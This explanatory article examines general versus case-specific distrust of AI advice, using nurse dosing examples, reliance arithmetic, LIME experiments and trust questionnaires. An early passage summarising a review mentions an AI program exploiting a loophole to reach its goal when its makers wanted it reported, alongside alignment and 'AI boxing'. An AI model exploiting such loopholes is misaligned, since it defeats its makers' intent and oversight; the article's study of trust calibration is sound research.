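# General and case-specific distrust of AI: how unpredictability affects whether people accept its advice

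## General and case-specific worries about unpredictable AI

Distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) often comes from not knowing what it will do, but people can be unsure about very different things. For example, one nurse may have no complaint about the software she works with but fear where AI is taking society, because she expects machines to end up making decisions that nobody can reverse. Another nurse on the same ward may have no particular view of the future but doubt the dose of blood thinner that the ward's software has just recommended for an elderly patient with failing kidneys. Either nurse might reject the recommendation, but a quick call to the pharmacist could settle only the second nurse's doubt.

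*Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 329 papers, calls general worries about AI global and case-specific ones local. It lists unpredictability as one of three broad causes of distrust. The other two are surveillance and manipulation, and the threat to human autonomy and dignity.

Afroogh and colleagues' global concerns are about the large-scale effects on society of machines with general intelligence. Part of the problem is alignment, which means giving such a system values and interests that match those of humans. The rest is verifying that the alignment worked. Researchers might wrongly believe that it had, and Afroogh and colleagues mention proposals for "AI boxing", which means confining a system to limit the damage from such a mistake.

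Local concerns are about what an AI will recommend in a specific case or do under specific circumstances. The review gives three examples. In a situation its training did not cover, a program may exploit a loophole to reach its goal when its makers would have wanted it to report the loophole. An AI may also use personal data in ways a human analyst would not. Autonomous weapons, such as swarms of drones, may escalate a conflict too fast for people to step in.

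This discussion takes up one paragraph in the preprint of a literature review. Afroogh and colleagues sorted topics that other scholars had raised; they did not ask users which worry they had, or test whether either one makes people refuse advice. The examples also don't fit neatly into the two categories. A war set off by drones would be a disaster for society as a whole, yet it is classed as local, and elsewhere in the review the exploited loophole appears as a small-scale relative of the alignment problem. A local worry therefore need not be minor; it is local because it concerns what a system does in an identifiable situation. None of the three examples shows a person weighing a piece of advice, so the nurse with the doubtful dose fits the definition better than he fits the examples.

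### AI in general, one system, one recommendation

The word "global" can be confusing because researchers also use it in a much narrower sense. In work on explainable AI, which aims to make a model's outputs understandable to people, a global explanation describes how one model behaves overall, and a local explanation accounts for its decision on one input. Afroogh and colleagues use "global" this way later in their review. They report that global explanations made no difference to immediate trust but improved people's later sense of understanding the AI, while local explanations helped most in critical situations or when the AI was making errors. These findings are about ways of explaining a model, not fears about AI's effect on society.

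It is safer to distinguish three levels: AI in general, one system, and one recommendation. A *global worry* is concern about what AI in general will do, including its effects on society. *System-level trust* is a person's trust in one AI system, averaged over its outputs. *Case-level trust* is trust in a single recommendation, and a *local worry* is the concern that an AI may go wrong in a particular recommendation or set of circumstances. The distinction between the system and the single output is old in computer science. Peters and Visser (2023) point out in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that the paper introducing LIME, an early and popular method of explaining individual outputs, already separated trusting a model from trusting a prediction, although it did not define trust.

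A person's answers at the three levels can differ. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that the question "Do people trust AI?" is incomplete unless it specifies which AI and for what task. They cite a survey of 48,340 people around the world in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than AI that manages staff. Trust at one level may still affect trust at another. In one model that Afroogh and colleagues describe, users first come to trust the government that regulates AI, then the companies that build it, and only then a specific application or recommendation. If trust does develop in this order, which is an empirical question, the nurse who fears for society would have trouble trusting any dose the program recommends, however good the program is.

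"Local" distrust can be a response to a doubtful output or to an unfamiliar circumstance. The nurse's doubt about the blood thinner was of the first kind, since it began when he saw the number. For the second kind, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at an American hospital group, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine. 75% said they would trust AI for stable patients, and 44% for critically ill patients. That part of the survey included no AI recommendations, so the clinicians' doubt varied with the patient's condition, not with a particular output. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, a senior cardiologist wanted proof that AI "works safely in our patients and in our hospital" before trusting it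 fully. Doubt of this kind can exist before the AI has produced anything, and a trial on local patients might remove it.

### Trust, distrust and reliance

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) defines *trust* as the willingness to rely on AI under risk and uncertainty, in the expectation that this will help one reach a goal. Researchers took this definition from work on relations between people. A nurse trusts an AI program if she would give the dose it recommends without recalculating it. If she has already worked out the same dose herself, she risks nothing by agreeing, so her agreement is little evidence of trust. *Distrust* is hesitance to rely on AI, accompanied by scepticism and watchfulness. A distrustful nurse recalculates the dose because she suspects that the program has overlooked the patient's kidney function.

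Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI. They hold that trust responds to goodwill or commitment in the other party, and that software has neither, so people can only rely on it as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues accept that this may be correct but observe that people still treat AI as something to trust. In a preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

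*Trustworthiness* is whatever in a system makes it deserve trust, and people often misjudge it. In an example from Afroogh and colleagues, an accurate program for predicting heart disease may be trustworthy, yet clinicians may not trust it because they cannot follow its logic. People can also trust a poor model because it has an attractive interface.

*Reliance* means acting on advice, whatever one says about it. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports both in an experiment with 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses. Each clinician judged one AI recommendation for each of 21 fictional patients, and the researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. The clinicians accepted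 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (half) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (about 16%). The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the acceptance figure may be slightly low and the rejection figure slightly high. On average, the clinicians said they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, yet they still accepted half of the wrong ones, so a trust rating cannot replace a record of what people did.

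Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with how reliable the AI is. A nurse with calibrated trust in a dosing program accepts its doses for ordinary adults but recalculates them for kidney patients, because she knows the program does worse there. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, remark that anyone who could always tell right advice from wrong would hardly need the advice. A more realistic aim is for users to know the system's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong, and to grow suspicious near it. Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Between map and maze*, a review of 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI, object that calling trust too high or too low assumes that somebody has decided the right amount, and that the literature leaves open who that is. This objection is strongest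 for trust in a whole system, where the right amount depends on which harms one minds more, and much weaker for a single dose with a known correct answer.

### Being wrong and being unpredictable

Unpredictability is different from inaccuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the dosing program always sets the dose too high for patients with kidney failure and gets everyone else's dose right. Once a nurse knows this pattern, she can disregard the program for those patients and rely on it for the rest, for whom it is more accurate than it is overall. Now suppose another program makes half as many mistakes, but on patients with nothing visible in common. It is more accurate overall but harder to supervise, because the nurse can't tell from the patient which doses to double-check.

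Peters and colleagues give a medical example of a foreseeable weakness. Mammography images dense breasts poorly, and a professional who knows this will be suspicious when an AI classifies such an image as cancerous, even if they know nothing about how the AI works.

Ordinary definitions of trust refer to anticipating what the other party will do, but Afroogh and colleagues suggest that users of AI need to anticipate whether the model is correct. That seems right for advice. The nurse needs some idea of when the program's number will be bad, but he does not need to predict the number itself, since he would have no use for the program if he could. His idea may be poor because he has seen too little of the program (epistemic uncertainty) or because its behaviour is partly random (aleatory uncertainty). If the program keeps learning after installation, its errors may also stop occurring where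 he has learned to expect them.

Opacity does not by itself make a system unpredictable, though popular accounts tend to confuse the two. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* grounds trust in predictability and then argues that AI is unpredictable because its inner workings are impenetrable. But patients trust medical treatments whose mechanisms they do not understand, a point Afroogh and colleagues take from the scholar Feldman, and a drug can have well-documented effects long before anyone knows why it works. Opacity does make it harder to foresee failures in untried conditions, which are what Afroogh and colleagues' local examples describe.

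### When distrust is useful

Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, explains why distrust should not always be reduced, although much of the literature treats it as a barrier to adoption. The effect of distrust depends on whether the system deserves trust. Distrusting a system that deserves trust wastes good advice. Trusting a system that does not deserve it is dangerous because errors go unchecked, so distrust is correct in that case. For public administration, Maggetti argues for "watchful trust", which comes with oversight.

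Peters and Visser go further and argue that people need some distrust even of good systems. Raising trust corrects under-reliance by making people more willing to follow advice, but lowering trust does not correct over-reliance in the same way, because people then follow less good advice as well as less bad advice. To reject only the bad advice, a user has to find reasons against particular outputs, and a distrustful person looks for such reasons. Peters and Visser therefore treat trust and distrust as two separate scales. A nurse can score high on both if she uses a dosing program every shift and checks every unusual dose. They also cite a series of psychology studies by Posten and Gino, which were not about AI, in which people in a distrustful frame of mind remembered more. In one of those studies, people in a trusting frame of mind accepted more misinformation.

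The claim that trust and distrust are two separate scales is still unproven. Peters and Scharlau repeatedly asked people how much they trusted and distrusted an AI's advice, and the answers were strongly negatively correlated, as you would expect if trust and distrust were two ends of a single scale. But the study used one question for each, and participants may just have reversed their first answer to get the second.

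The same research tested the practical side of the argument and found little support for it. In four experiments with a total of 131 participants, people sorted geometric shapes or judged whether pictures were real or fake, with advice from what they believed was an AI. Partway through, the advice got worse in steps, from 90% correct down to 45%. Some participants had first read an instruction to remain sceptical and check each piece of advice; the others had read neutral information. The sceptical instruction helped in only one of the four experiments. Overall, it slightly reduced over-reliance but appeared to increase under-reliance. Participants had little at stake beyond a bonus payment, so clinicians might behave differently.

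This is more or less the asymmetry that Peters and Visser described, since a single warning before the first case encourages people to doubt without specifying what they should doubt. Timing may also matter, as Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout did reduce over-reliance. Peters and colleagues cite a warning from psychology that distrust can also do harm, leading people to neglect correct information and even to believe in conspiracies. The proposed remedy is a habit of pausing before accepting or rejecting anything.

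## Why an average says little about a single recommendation

Long before today's AI, researchers who studied autopilots and industrial controllers asked how closely people's trust in a machine matches what it can do. Their theories, and some simple arithmetic, suggest that general distrust should make people reject good and bad advice alike, while case-specific distrust should make them reject mostly bad advice, as long as they doubt the right cases.

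### Matching trust to the case

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. They argue that trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator who trusts a controller may not have time to switch it on.

Lee and See judge trust by its resolution and specificity as well as its calibration. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with a system's ability. A nurse's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a dosing program that is right 70% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the nurse might trust a program's antibiotic doses but not its blood thinner doses. With high temporal specificity, her trust would change whenever circumstances made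 the program better or worse.

A person can therefore be right about a system's average accuracy and still misjudge a single recommendation. If nearly all of a program's errors are in patients with kidney failure, a nurse who correctly believes that it gets 95% of doses right may accept its doses for those patients when she should question them.

Lee and See report some evidence that the pattern of errors matters as well as their size. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Most of the experiments they reviewed used simplified simulations of working systems, where an operator can correct for a constant error the same way each time. Someone receiving advice about a series of different patients has fewer chances to do that.

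Newer work on AI also separates people's overall impression of a system from their individual decisions to rely on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health advice from language models, cites an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task affected how much people relied on an AI but not how much they trusted it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis explain why trust ratings can differ from what people do. People can trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or they may have to rely on a system they don't trust.

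### How a general attitude could affect one decision

If trust can be this specific, a person's view of AI in general may not affect their response to one recommendation. Lee and See looked at research on human relationships and found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. For example, employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's apparent ability, integrity and goodwill, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether it seems supportive and fair. By analogy, a person could think badly of AI in general but well of one program. The analogy is limited, though, because people usually know their supervisor far better than they know a new piece of software.

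Hoff and Bashir (2015), a paper also called *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 studies and presented a model in which the user's knowledge of the system is central. The model divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which exists before they use a given system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. In a self-driving car, these include the weather, whether the car is overtaking, and how confident the driver feels, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some of it forms before use and the rest during use, as *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains.

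These layers don't correspond exactly to global and local worries. Someone may fear what AI will do to society and still have an ordinary tendency to trust machines. Situational trust can also apply to a whole night shift, whereas doubt about a dose applies to one number. Still, the model implies that a general attitude should matter most when people know little else. Lee and See report this pattern in relationships between people, where a trusting disposition matters most in ambiguous situations and less as the relationship develops. The nurse who fears for society should therefore differ from her colleagues much more in her first week with the dosing program than after a year of seeing which doses were right.

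In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, Alarcon and Capiola (2025) make a similar prediction for AI but allow general beliefs more influence. In their theory, which they have not yet tested as a whole, these beliefs can stand in for information about an unfamiliar system, change how a person interprets the information the system provides, or affect behaviour directly. If beliefs do affect behaviour directly, experience with the program may not help, because a nurse could reject a dose that she believes to be correct. Alarcon and Capiola also describe "all-or-none thinking", the belief that people should abandon a machine once it makes a mistake.

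People who tend to trust automation can be better at catching its errors than people who don't. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, when an automated system's reliability stayed constant, people with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures, and people with a weak tendency detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but they say that this needs more research.

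### Trusting a model and trusting a prediction

Computer scientists drew a similar distinction when asking when to use a model at all. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. A nurse needs to trust a particular prediction to give a dose based on it, while a hospital deciding whether to install the program needs to trust the model.

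LIME explains a single prediction by making many slightly altered copies of the input and measuring how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple model to those results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for this and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what they know about flu. To help people judge the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues show them a varied selection of explained predictions. On this view, people should accept a recommendation when the reasons for it make sense to them, and should base their trust in the model on many such judgments.

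The paper also shows how badly an average can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94.0% of test messages from the same collection. Using LIME, they found that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly always in those about atheism. They then removed many of these clues and trained a second version, which scored 88.6% on the test messages. On a new set of web pages, where guessing would have scored 50%, the first version scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so choosing between them by their test scores would have meant choosing the worse one.

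In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to label any animal in snow a wolf. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and 10 of the 27 trusted it to work well in the real world. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 did.

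Once participants knew that the classifier relied on snow, they could predict its output for almost any photograph, but they still would not have known when to accept it. The classifier labels a snowy picture "wolf" whichever animal is in it, so the label is useless to someone who can't already tell the two animals apart. Participants were right to distrust the whole model, because there was no recognisable group of photographs on which its advice was useful. Other systems do give useful advice on a recognisable group of cases, and with those it is better to be more selective about which advice to distrust.

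### Errors with and without a pattern

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. The user, deciding alone, would be right 70% of the time on any kind of case. If the 10 cases the AI gets wrong make up a kind that the user can recognise, such as patients with kidney failure, the user can decide those 10 alone and accept the other 90 recommendations. The user gets 7 of the 10 right, so together they get 97 right.

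Now suppose the 10 errors have nothing visible in common. The best policy is to accept everything, which gives 90 right answers. A user who vaguely distrusts the AI might override 10 recommendations at random. On average, the AI would have been right in 9 of those cases and the user would be right in 7, so the total falls to 88. A user who distrusts the AI enough to reject everything gets 70 right.

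| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | What the user does | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Recognisable | Decides the 10 error-prone cases alone | 97 |
| 90% | Scattered | Accepts everything | 90 |
| 90% | Scattered | Overrides 10 cases at random | 88 |
| 90% | Scattered | Rejects everything | 70 |
| 85% | Recognisable | Decides the 15 error-prone cases alone | 95.5 |

The last row of the table is for a less accurate AI with recognisable errors. The user decides 15 cases alone and gets 10.5 of them right on average, for a total of 95.5. That is better than anyone can do with the 90%-accurate AI if its errors are scattered. With this user's help, an AI with recognisable errors would need to be right only about 67% of the time to reach 90 right answers, which is slightly less accurate than the user.

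The user doesn't have to recognize wrong recommendations perfectly either. Suppose the user overrides 10 recommendations that look suspicious and gets 7 of those cases right. If 3 of the recommendations were wrong, the AI would also have been right in 7 cases, so overriding makes no difference. If more than 3 were wrong, overriding improves the result. Acting on doubt therefore helps whenever the user would be right more often than the AI in the doubtful cases.

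*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) concludes that "predictable performance may be worth a slight sacrifice in AI accuracy". Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to do well in the cases where a user would accept their advice, even if they did worse elsewhere. The users were simulated, and the results were mixed. On a dataset for predicting deaths in hospital, one classifier became 0.4 percentage points less accurate. The benefit to the team, estimated from the classifier's own probabilities, rose from 0.694 to 0.760 per case, but the benefit calculated from the true outcomes fell from 0.80 to 0.765. An AI can be worth more to a team than its accuracy suggests, but training one to be a better teammate is harder than the arithmetic implies. In other experiments, with human participants, Bansal and colleagues tested whether people can learn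 an AI's error boundary.

### When mistakes are costly

The first example counts all mistakes equally and assumes that users lose nothing by deciding a case themselves. In a second example, the user can check a recommendation, which always reveals the right answer but means losing *k*. The user gains *b* by acting on right advice and loses *c* by acting on wrong advice.

If the advice has a probability *p* of being right, accepting it without checking is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Checking it is worth *b* − *k*, whatever the advice was. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

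*p* > 1 − *k*/(*b* + *c*).

Let *b* be 1 and *k* be 0.2. If the loss from a mistake is 1, the threshold is 0.90, so a user who knows only that the AI is right 95% of the time should accept its advice. If the loss is 9, the threshold rises to 0.98, and the same user should check every recommendation. A user can therefore accept an AI's advice on minor matters and refuse it on serious ones without being inconsistent, even though the AI hasn't changed.

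A user who can tell safer recommendations from riskier ones can do better than accepting or checking them all. Suppose the 95% average comes from 80 cases in which the AI is right 99% of the time and 20 in which it is right 79% of the time. If a mistake subtracts 9, accepting everything is worth 50 over the 100 cases and checking everything is worth 80. Accepting the 80 safer recommendations and checking the other 20 is worth 88, with a fifth as much checking. As the stakes rise, the average becomes less useful and knowledge about the individual case more valuable.

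### When users cannot tell good advice from bad

Both examples make case-specific doubt look better than it is, because they assume that users know which cases to doubt, when real users often have only a rough idea. Suppose users of the 90%-accurate AI rejected half of the wrong recommendations and about 16% of the right ones, as the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment did. They would override 5 of its 10 errors but also about 15 of its 90 right answers. If they were 70% accurate on the cases they decided alone, they would end up with about 89 right answers, slightly fewer than the 90 they would get by accepting everything. The clinicians could tell bad advice from good to some extent, but when errors are rare, rejecting good advice can cancel out the benefit of catching bad advice. This illustration is rough, since more than half of the advice in that experiment was wrong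 and people would probably reject less from a better AI.

An AI can help by displaying its confidence in each recommendation, but the display may mislead. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) set the line between confident and unsure at 70% and separated out the cases in which the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. A user who relies on the displayed number to find recommendations that are 99% likely to be right will accept some bad advice if that number is too high. Other kinds of help have also had mixed results. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention made people's reliance more appropriate, five found that it made reliance less appropriate, and six found no clear effect. Nearly all the studies used novices, so experts might do better.

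Users also need to know how good their own judgement is, because overriding a doubtful recommendation with a worse answer does not help. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system that was based on their behaviour and performed exactly as well. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) found that people's self-confidence significantly influenced whether they followed an AI's recommendations, whatever its stated accuracy. People may therefore refuse advice mainly because they are confident in themselves, rather than because they distrust AI in general or in the particular case.

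Checking can also fail, and Bansal and colleagues' version of the threshold allows for this. If the value of a right answer is 1 and the user's own answer is right with probability *a*, the user should accept advice when its chance of being right is at least *a* − *k*/(1 + *c*). With perfect checking, *a* is 1 and the threshold at the higher stakes is 0.98, as before. If the user is right only 95% of the time after checking, the threshold falls to 0.93, and the AI with the 95% average meets it. As mistakes become more serious, the effort of checking matters less and the threshold approaches *a*. When the stakes are very high, the user should go with whichever answer is more likely to be right, so serious consequences are a good reason to reject an AI's advice only if the user has a more reliable answer.

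The formula also assumes that the user is equally good at every case, but people and AI may find the same cases difficult. If the user in the first example got only 3 of the AI's 10 error-prone cases right, the pair would score 93 instead of 97.

General distrust can still be reasonable. When the penalty for a mistake is 9 and users can't tell safe recommendations from risky ones, they are right to check everything, even if the AI averages 95%. Users can also be justified in distrusting the average itself, as with the classifier that fell from 94.0% to 57.3%. A user who is right 70% of the time should accept every recommendation from an AI that scores 94.0% but none from one that scores 57.3%.

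Whether general distrust lasts may depend on whether people check the advice or ignore it. Lee and See describe a loop in which people don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and have no reason to trust it more. They add that the loop depends on what people can observe. An operator has to hand over the pump to see how an automatic pump controller performs, but can watch a system that points out possible targets without acting on what it shows. AI advice is more like the second system. A nurse who checks every dose because she distrusts AI will gradually find out which doses the program gets wrong, and can then check only those. She won't learn this if she dismisses the recommendations without reading them.

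## How general distrust and case-specific distrust are measured

A nurse who rejects a dose recommended by an AI program may fear AI in general, distrust that program, or doubt that particular dose. The patient's chart shows only the rejection. To distinguish these reasons, researchers use questionnaires about AI, questionnaires about a particular system, and records of what people do with each recommendation.

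Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite estimates that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with a questionnaire and that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust. Questionnaire scores from different studies can be hard to compare because researchers mean different things by trust. Of the 82 healthcare papers that Piehl and colleagues reviewed, 30 treated trust as a matter of the system's properties, such as reliability, 19 as an attitude of the user and 12 as a belief.

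### Attitudes to AI in general

Schepman and Rodway's General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale consists of 20 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Twelve are positive, such as "Artificial intelligence can provide new economic opportunities for this country", and eight are negative, such as "Artificial intelligence is used to spy on people". Researchers reverse the scores on the negative statements, so a low score on that part means strong worry. According to *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway advise against combining the two parts into one total. That seems wise, since a person can expect great benefits from AI and still be afraid of it.

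Of the measures here, the negative half comes closest to measuring global worry, but it covers much more than unpredictability. For example, it includes spying, a form of surveillance, which Afroogh and colleagues list as a separate cause of distrust. None of the eight statements mentions unpredictability, and the closest is that AI systems make many errors. A nurse who worries about spying could get the same score as one who worries that nobody can foresee what AI will do.

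A general score also hides differences between uses of AI. *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend* reports that Schepman and Rodway found people felt positive about AI in astronomy, law and pharmacology but negative about it in healthcare and psychological counselling. Some researchers have therefore written attitude scales for a single field. *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* describes one for defence, which began as 29 statements.

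In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) wrote statements with blanks that researchers fill in to suit their field. The same item can be about an AI that recommends a medical treatment or one that recommends hiring an applicant. People rate twelve such items from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening). The items cover four things an AI might do: recognise something, predict how it will develop, recommend an action, or decide on the action itself. Kieslich and colleagues developed the scale because they were dissatisfied with an earlier four-question measure of fear, which mixed AI in general with robots that act on their own and machines that replace workers.

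Kieslich and colleagues tried the scale on 891 people in Germany, asking each about medicine, hiring or loans. The 301 people asked about medicine gave an average rating of 2.3 to an AI that recommends a treatment and 4.0 to one that decides on a treatment. Those asked about hiring gave an average of 3.2 to an AI that recommends whom to hire. These averages may not hold for Germans as a whole, since 82% of the participants had the country's highest school-leaving certificate. But the gap between recommending and deciding is large, and a single question about "AI in medicine" would not show it. A nurse might gladly accept advice from the dosing program but object strongly if it set the doses itself.

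The scale measures how threatening a use of AI seems, but not why. Someone who rates loan decisions at 5 may expect the AI to be erratic or to discriminate in a predictable way.

### Propensity to trust machines

Other questionnaires measure a person's tendency to trust, which Hoff and Bashir call dispositional trust. One has six statements, including "My tendency to trust machines is high". It appears in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a set of four studies in which people read about an AI and rated how much they trusted it. In one study, 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. When the AI performed well, people with a strong tendency to trust machines trusted it more, but when it performed badly, the link was inconsistent. People's tendency to trust other people was not significantly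 linked to their trust in any of the three AIs.

The same study compared how well people's general tendency to trust machines and their trust in a particular AI predicted whether they intended to use that AI. Once the researchers accounted for trust in the particular AI, the general tendency did not significantly improve the prediction. It could still matter indirectly, by increasing people's trust in the particular AI.

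These scales may predict behaviour better when their wording is more specific. In one experiment, 55 people played a betting game with a small humanoid robot, and the size of their bets served as a measure of trust. Beforehand they filled in three questionnaires, including a standard scale about trusting "technology" and a copy that replaced this word with "automated agent". Only the reworded copy predicted both how trustworthy people thought the robot was and how they bet. The sample was small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The reworded scale is also less general, because "automated agent" describes the robot much more closely than "technology" does. Even more specific wording would turn a question about AI into a question about one system.

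### Trust in one system: one scale or two?

The most widely used questionnaire about trust in a particular system is the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote for automation in 2000. Seven of its statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". In their data, trust and distrust had a correlation of about −0.95, where −1 would mean they were exact opposites. They concluded that the two were ends of a single scale.

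Scharowski and colleagues tested this conclusion on AI. They showed 1,485 Americans two short videos each, one of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other badly. For example, the bad chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, people filled in the questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues then used factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying attitudes would produce the pattern of answers. Two attitudes fitted the answers clearly better than one, although even the two-attitude model missed one of the three standards of fit they used.

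They recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, because a single score can't distinguish inexperience with a system from bad experience with it. A nurse on her first day with the dosing program has little reason to trust or distrust it, so she should score low on both. A nurse who has seen it recommend dangerous doses should score low on trust and high on distrust. If researchers combine the scores, both nurses may look untrusting.

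*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two groups of statements but kept the single score. Its researchers could not rule out that the groups reflected the wording, since the distrust statements are also the ones with reversed scores. People often respond differently to negative statements whatever the subject. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could explain their result too, but they think there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. A better test would include positively worded statements of distrust and negatively worded statements of trust, to see whether the answers group by meaning or by wording.

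It would also need an AI that gives people reason for both trust and distrust. Each of Scharowski and colleagues' videos showed a system that was either good or bad throughout, so viewers had little reason to feel both. When the chatbot behaved well, average trust was 4.57 out of 7 and average distrust was 2.31. When it behaved badly, average trust was 2.00 and average distrust was 4.81. A system that writes good poems but invents references would give people reason to score high on both. A dosing program that fails only with kidney patients would too, though the two scores would not identify which patients the nurse was worried about.

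Situational trust scales come closer to measuring case-specific distrust. Holthausen's *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* introduced one because existing measures of trust were too general. Scharowski and colleagues gave its six statements to the people who watched the vehicle. On the older questionnaire, average trust was 4.10 for the safe vehicle and 2.06 for the unsafe one, a difference of about 2 points. On the situational scale, the averages were 4.58 and 1.52, a difference of about 3. The comparison is rough because the two questionnaires label their answers differently, but it suggests that people react more strongly to a failure when they rate the situation in which it happened.

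### Whether a system feels predictable

None of these questionnaires isolates unpredictability. The simplest remedy, a single question about how comfortable people are with unpredictable outcomes, can't separate general distrust from case-specific distrust. A nurse might give a low rating because she fears what AI will do to society, or because she expects a dosing program to get a patient's dose wrong. Researchers also can't use a single question to check whether people answer consistently.

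Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire groups four statements on understanding and predictability. One is "The system reacts unpredictably", and another concerns understanding why things happened. Combining understanding and predictability in one score is a problem because a system can be predictable without being understood. A middling score could come from someone who finds the system predictable but hard to understand, or from someone who understands it well enough to know that it is erratic. The evidence for the grouping is also incomplete. According to the expert checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), Körber tested the questionnaire's reliability and validity but did not run a further test of whether the statements group as intended, and added two statements after the analysis.

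Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire that measures only perceived predictability, which they define as how well users feel they can predict what a system will do. They distinguish two reasons why users might feel they can't.

*Epistemic* unpredictability comes from having too little experience with a system. In her first week, the nurse can't predict what the dosing program will recommend for very underweight patients because she hasn't treated any. More experience would solve this. *Aleatory* unpredictability comes from randomness in the system itself. If the program recommends 4 mg for a patient and then 6 mg when she enters exactly the same details again, she can learn from experience how much its answers vary, but not which answer will come next.

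Schuff and colleagues add a third facet, *effective* predictability, which is the overall feeling of being able to predict the system. The final questionnaire has two statements for each facet. People rate all six from 1 to 7, and their score is the average.

| Facet | What the user feels | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | "I have seen enough of this system" | "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves"; a statement about knowing its likely responses from past ones |
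| Aleatory | "This system is consistent" | "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior"; "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions" |
| Effective | "I can predict this system" | "The system behaves in a predictable manner"; "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" |

To write the statements, Schuff and colleagues first asked 20 people what "understanding an AI system" meant to them. Most mentioned predictability unprompted. Another 20 people described what it is like to feel able to predict an AI, and one of them wanted AI to be "just unpredictable enough". Schuff and colleagues then wrote 60 candidate statements. Six experts rated these for relevance and clarity, and 25 members of the public explained how they understood the remaining statements. This left 12 statements for the first large study.

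In that study, 200 people looked at examples from an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. There were five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the program was. In one version, the program sorted blue circles inconsistently, and there were no examples of blue triangles. Participants predicted the program's output for three shapes and then rated the 12 statements. Schuff and colleagues kept six statements and dropped those that performed less well or overlapped with others.

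People answered the six statements very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.961. The correlations between the three facets ranged from 0.876 to 0.901, so a single average is enough for most purposes. Scores also differed between versions of the program, as they should if the questionnaire works, but only for six of the ten possible pairs.

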